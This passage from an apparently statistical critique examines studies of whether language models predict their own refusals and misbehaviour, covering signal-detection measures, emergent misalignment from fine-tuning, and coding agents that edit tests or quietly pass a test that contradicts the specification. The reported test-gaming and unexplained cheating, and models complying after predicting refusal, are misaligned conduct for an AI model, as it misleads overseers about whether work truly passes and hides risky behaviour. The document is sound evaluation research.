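| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks best and Llama worst by accuracy and ECE, but Sonnet 4 ranks best, Llama second and GPT-5.2 last by *d*′. Gondil attributes Llama's low accuracy to its bias towards predicting refusal. With no bias (a criterion of 0), a *d*′ of 3.29 would give an accuracy of 95%.

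Llama's answers provide no practical way to move the criterion. It gave 79% of its predictions the highest confidence rating, but only 76% of those were correct. That is below its overall accuracy, so discarding the less confident predictions lowers accuracy.

Gondil also reports an improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, based on accuracy, calibration and results on borderline requests. Sonnet 4 has the higher *d*′, but the difference is too uncertain to conclude that the newer model is worse. Sonnet 4 failed to predict only 3 of its refusals. The exact 95% interval for that miss rate would allow a *d*′ from about 3.1 to 4.1, even if the false alarm rate were known with certainty.

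On the example set, *d*′ partly removes the effect of the threshold. It is 2.52 if the exact predictor answers "yes" for group C only, and 2.31 if the predictor answers "yes" for groups B and C. The yes/no AUROCs for the same answers differ more, at 0.760 and 0.873. But if the evidence followed two bell curves of equal width, these *d*′ values would mean a full AUROC of about 0.95 or 0.96, and the true figure is 0.895. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits curves of unequal width instead. This requires more than one threshold, which Gondil's confidence ratings could supply.

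A hit rate of 0% or 100% makes *d*′ infinite. Gondil avoids this with a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of positives, and does the same for false alarms and negatives. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) says such corrections keep estimates robust when responses are very uneven. When positives are rare, however, the correction can give a positive *d*′ to a predictor that cannot tell positives from negatives. The denier answers "no" to everything, but with 57 positives and 9,943 negatives in the example set, its corrected hit rate is 0.5/58 and its corrected false alarm rate is 0.5/9,944, which gives a *d*′ of 1.5.

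### Three wordings per request

Gondil ran each request once in each of three wordings. A request's refusal rate is the share of those wordings that the model refused, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Gondil sorts requests into four groups by this rate (0–20%, 20–40%, 60–80% and 80–100%) and finds at most one request per model between 40% and 60%. The paper takes this as evidence that models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous.

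A request tested in three wordings can only have a measured refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so none can fall between 40% and 60%, however ambiguous the behaviour is. If the model refuses a request with a probability of 50% in every wording, the request has a 75% chance of a mixed result, which puts it in one of the two middle groups, and a 25% chance of looking perfectly consistent. GPT-5.2 had 75 requests with mixed results, about as many as 100 requests with true refusal rates of 40% to 50% would produce. The same data would also fit a model for which no request is ambiguous but whose response depends on the wording.

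The one exception Gondil mentions is a question about the chemicals in explosives, on which Sonnet 4.5 has an accuracy of 50%. Three predictions cannot give that figure either, so the number of usable results must have been even. Perhaps one result was missing or the request appeared twice, but the paper does not explain it.

The paper also does not explain the extra data for Llama. It lists 900 results for each of the other models and 1,070 for Llama "with additional variants". These add up to 3,770, but the paper gives a total of 3,754. Llama's scores are also inconsistent. Its *d*′ and criterion imply a false alarm rate of 22%, while its accuracy of 68.7% on requests that it almost never refused implies about 31%. A rough recalculation from the accuracies in the four groups puts Llama's *d*′ between 2.3 and 2.7. If that is right, Llama's sensitivity is closer to GPT-5.2's than to the Claude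 models', and the contrast between its high *d*′ and low accuracy is much weaker.

Results for the three wordings of a request are not independent. The published interval for Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, 94.4% to 96.9%, is about as wide as 900 independent results would give. If the three wordings always succeeded or failed together, the interval should be 1.7 times as wide.

### The drop at the boundary

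Gondil's main finding is that *d*′ drops on requests that a model sometimes refuses. For GPT-5.2, *d*′ falls from 1.78 on requests in the group with the lowest refusal rates to 0.51 on those refused 20% to 40% of the time.

The figure of 1.78 probably does not measure sensitivity. With three wordings, a request with a refusal rate below 20% has no refusals, so the group contains no positives and its hit rate is undefined. The correction turns 0 hits out of 0 into 0.5 out of 1, a hit rate of 50%, for which *z* is 0, so *d*′ depends only on the false alarm rate. GPT-5.2 was right on 96.4% of the wordings in this group, for which the formula gives exactly 1.78. Sonnet 4's accuracies in the lowest and highest groups, 93.8% and 100%, give about 1.5 and 2.8, the ends of the range that Gondil reports for clear cases. Llama's accuracy in the lowest group would give about 0.5, which is outside that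 range. The size of the drop has no clear meaning because its starting point comes from the correction.

Low scores on mixed requests can still reflect models' poor ability to predict their own behaviour, but chance limits how well any predictor can do on these requests. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse each of a request's three wordings, and happens to refuse one. Nobody could have predicted which one. Even predictions based on the model's exact refusal rates would have a *d*′ of 0 on such requests and an accuracy of at most 67%. If the wording fully determined the response, a perfect predictor would be right every time.

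| Accuracy on mixed requests | One refusal in three | Two refusals in three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The Claude models did better than 67%, which suggests that they could partly predict which wordings they would refuse. These accuracies may be the experiment's best evidence of detailed self-prediction, although Gondil treats them as a weakness. GPT-5.2's results are close to those of a predictor that knows how it usually treats each request but nothing about the effect of the wording.

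With only one response per wording, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between these scores and 100% is due to chance. Larsen ran each request five times with the same wording at temperature 1, and 12% to 24% of requests got mixed labels, depending on the model. In Gondil's data, 6% to 25% of requests had mixed results across three wordings. Chance could therefore account for much of the mixing in Gondil's data, although the two studies used different models and labels. Gondil accepts that the drop reflects real uncertainty in the models' behaviour and not only a failure of introspection. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to run each wording several times, using some runs to sort the requests and others to score the predictions.

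### What counts as a refusal, and who else could predict it

When only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls to 56.8% and Llama, at 79.7%, overtakes it. Llama may overtake the Claude models too. Gondil reports that the Claude and GPT models lose 15 to 32 percentage points, which leaves Sonnet 4 with at most 78.0% and Sonnet 4.5 with at most 80.7%. Llama would then rank first or second instead of last. Gondil nevertheless states that the primary findings hold under both definitions.

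The published counts also imply that at most about 75 of GPT-5.2's roughly 360 refusals were full refusals. A rule that always predicted compliance would then be right at least 92% of the time under the strict definition. GPT-5.2 may have scored low because it predicted that it would refuse fully, or because it interpreted "refuse" to include partial refusals when Gondil asked.

The harm levels that Gondil assigned to the requests can serve as an outside predictor for comparison, which the experiment lacks. The paper gives refusal rates of 0.3% for level 3 ("borderline") and 57% for level 4 ("likely harmful"), which appear to be Sonnet 4's. If Sonnet 4 also refused everything at level 5 and nothing at levels 1 and 2, it refused about 236 of the 900 wordings. That agrees with the 235 that its *d*′, criterion and error counts imply.

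A rule that predicts refusal for every request at levels 4 and 5 would then make about 65 errors, for an accuracy of 93%. Sonnet 4 made 63 errors when predicting its own refusals. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because choosing its cutoff required knowing the results. Still, Sonnet 4's accuracy is no evidence of privileged knowledge if a person's rough sorting of the requests predicts its refusals equally well. Gondil also asked each model to rate the harmfulness of every request, so a fairer test would be whether those ratings and the model's predictions together predict refusals better than the ratings alone.

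### Counting compliance as misbehaviour

Refusal is usually the desired response to a harmful request, so a safety test should treat compliance as the event to predict. This change doesn't affect accuracy. It doesn't affect *d*′ either, because the new hit rate is 1 − *F*, the new false alarm rate is 1 − *H*, and *z*(1 − *q*) = −*z*(*q*). But the criterion changes sign, becoming 0.42 for Sonnet 4 and 0.86 for Llama. These two models seemed cautious because they over-predicted refusal, but the same bias means that they under-predict their own misbehaviour.

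Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then complied 60 times. Each case counts as a missed misbehaviour if complying was harmful, but many may have been harmless, since 27 of Sonnet 4's errors were on borderline requests. At level 4, it complied with about 65 of 150 wordings and made 31 prediction errors. In at least 28 of those errors, it predicted a refusal and then complied. If all compliance at level 4 counts as misbehaviour, Sonnet 4 failed to predict between 43% and 48% of it, despite an overall accuracy of 93%. But when it predicted that it would comply with a level 4 request, it was correct at least 92% of the time.

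This way of counting supports Gondil's conclusion that Sonnet 4.5 is better than Sonnet 4. The published scores imply that Sonnet 4.5 predicted refusal and then complied about 16 times, compared with 60 for Sonnet 4, even though Sonnet 4.5 has the lower *d*′. A developer who wants warnings would prefer Sonnet 4.5 because it is less inclined to predict refusal.

Gondil recommends trusting Sonnet 4.5's most confident predictions and sending the rest to a person. The confident predictions made up 85% of the total and were right 98.3% of the time. But they included about 13 of Sonnet 4.5's 39 errors, so about a third would never reach a person. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the 13 were harmful responses that the model had predicted it would not give, which the paper does not report.

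### A correlation across fifteen models

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff compared models instead of inputs. They took three sizes of GPT-4.1 and trained one copy of each on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and another on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They then trained each altered model on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. The 3 original models, 6 misaligned ones and 6 realigned ones make 15 variants.

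To measure harmfulness, every variant answered 320 provocative prompts ten times each, and a judge model rated the responses. To measure intentions, it chose between options such as avoiding harm and accepting harm that served its goals. To measure self-assessment, it described itself in four formats, including a choice between "harmless" and "harmful" and a numerical rating. Across variants, harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with harmful intentions and 0.79 with self-assessment. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking models about themselves can give useful information about their safety.

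These correlations concern differences between models, whereas recognising a dangerous input requires a model to distinguish between its own inputs. Let *s<sub>m</sub>*(*x*) be the rate that model *m* states for input *x*, and *p<sub>m</sub>*(*x*) its true rate. If every model gets the same number of inputs, the overall covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(*s*, *p*) = Cov<sub>*m*</sub>(*s̄<sub>m</sub>*, *p̄<sub>m</sub>*) + E<sub>*m*</sub>[Cov<sub>*x*</sub>(*s<sub>m</sub>*(*x*), *p<sub>m</sub>*(*x*))].

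The first part compares the models' averages, and the second compares inputs within each model. Either can be large while the other is zero. Suppose we create 15 versions of the model in the example by multiplying all its rates by a different constant for each version. If every version predicts its own average rate for every input, the correlation across versions is 1, but each version has an AUROC of 0.5, so its predictions would not help a developer pick out inputs from group C. If each version instead ranks its inputs perfectly, but the more harmful versions underestimate their rates more, the correlation across versions can be negative.

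Vaugrante and colleagues did not ask the variants about particular prompts, so their experiment does not test whether a model can tell which situations lead it to behave harmfully. Their result is compatible with the weak correlations that Blandfort and Pawar found within each model, because a model may have learned that it is generally harmful without being able to tell when it will be.

Even as a comparison of models, the correlation of 0.90 depends heavily on the large differences that the training created. All the original models were nearly harmless, and the variants trained on wrong trivia were very harmful. Recalculated from the published averages for the questions about harm, the correlation is 0.88 across all 15 variants but 0.54 across the 6 realigned ones. Six variants are too few for a reliable estimate, but they bear on the practical question of whether a model is safe after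 corrective training.

The realigned version of the smallest trivia model shows how this could go wrong. It had the same harmfulness score as the misaligned medium-sized trivia model, 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it chose the harmful option 3% of the time, compared with 95% for the other model.

Part of that contrast may come from the harmfulness score. Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the most harmful of the ten responses to each prompt, which makes the score resemble an any-in-10 label. If each response were either fully harmful or harmless, a misbehaviour rate as low as 9% per response could produce a score of 0.60. A model that states harmful intentions 3% of the time would then be understating its misbehaviour much less than the two scores suggest. Averaging all ten responses would show how much of the contrast comes from the scoring, and could also change how the variants rank.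 Asking each variant about each of the 320 prompts would test whether it can tell which prompts are more likely to make it misbehave, which the study did not test.

### Stated willingness and actual cheating

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether what models say about shortcuts predicts whether they cheat. They first gave each model 200 workplace dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. For half of these, they told the model to assume human-like impulses. Five models then worked as agents on 20 small coding tasks. In each task, one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote code that passed the wrong one. Each model attempted each task six times, under three levels of pressure, each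 with and without a warning that a person would review its changes.

| Model | Chose the shortcut in dilemmas | Cheated on coding tasks | Cheated without clearly explaining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 200 | 86% | 70% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 of 400 | 69% and 65% | 44% and 46% |

Ozer and Nti found a rank correlation of 0.30 (*p* = 0.27) between stated willingness and cheating across 15 cells, one for each combination of model and pressure level. They write that a model's statements did not predict its actions in these settings, though they also call the correlation imprecise.

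A *p*-value of 0.27 means that the data are compatible with no relationship, but it doesn't show that there is none. If the 15 cells were independent, the approximate 95% interval for the correlation would run from −0.25 to 0.70, so stated willingness could be anything from a slightly misleading predictor to a useful one. With 15 cells, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant, so the experiment would probably have missed a moderate relationship.

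The cells are also not independent, because three come from each model and a model that cheats a lot at one level of pressure tends to do so at the others. If each model's cells moved together completely, there would be only five observations, and the interval would widen to between −0.79 and 0.93. With so few observations, one model can decide the result. Of the four models left without GPT-5.6, the two that stated some willingness to cheat both did so and the two that stated none never did, which gives a rank correlation of at least 0.78. When Ozer and Nti added Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3, which cheated in 100% and 69% of attempts after stating almost no willingness, the correlation over 21 cells fell to 0.08, with an interval of −0.36 to 0.49, again assuming independence.

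Combining models and pressure levels in one correlation also mixes two questions. One is whether models that state more willingness to cheat actually cheat more, and the other is whether conditions that raise a given model's stated willingness also raise its cheating. DeepSeek chose the shortcut in 25% of the role-play dilemmas without pressure and 65% under a threat of shutdown, but the same threat did not change average cheating on the coding tasks among the three models that cheated. A single correlation across all models and pressure levels cannot show such a difference, and three pressure levels per model are too few to measure it well.

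Almost all the variation in stated willingness came from role play. When models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas. Without the role-play answers, nearly every cell would have a stated rate of 0, so the correlation would be meaningless or undefined. The positive correlation therefore depends on answers that models gave when told to imagine human impulses, and those answers are not self-predictions.

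GPT-5.6 chose the honest option in all 200 dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 attempts at the coding tasks. That gap is far too large to be chance, and no correlation is needed to show it. The result supports Ozer and Nti's narrower conclusion that a stated refusal does not guarantee honest behaviour. It does not show that GPT-5.6 would have wrongly predicted its behaviour on the coding tasks, because the dilemmas described other situations. A further experiment could test this by showing GPT-5.6 one of the coding tasks and asking whether its code would pass the test that contradicts the specification.

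The size of the gap also depends on what counts as cheating. Kimi and Qwen both cheated about 69% of the time, but Kimi clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating attempts. If only unexplained cheating counts, Kimi's rate falls to 11% and Qwen's to 44%.

Ozer and Nti found an even larger effect when they added an instruction to follow the specification whenever a test contradicted it, leave that test failing and report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts with this instruction. In the matching attempts without it, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time. With the instruction, GPT-5.6's record of never choosing a shortcut would have matched its behaviour perfectly. A "no" from any other model would also have matched that model's behaviour, even if the model always denies misbehaviour.
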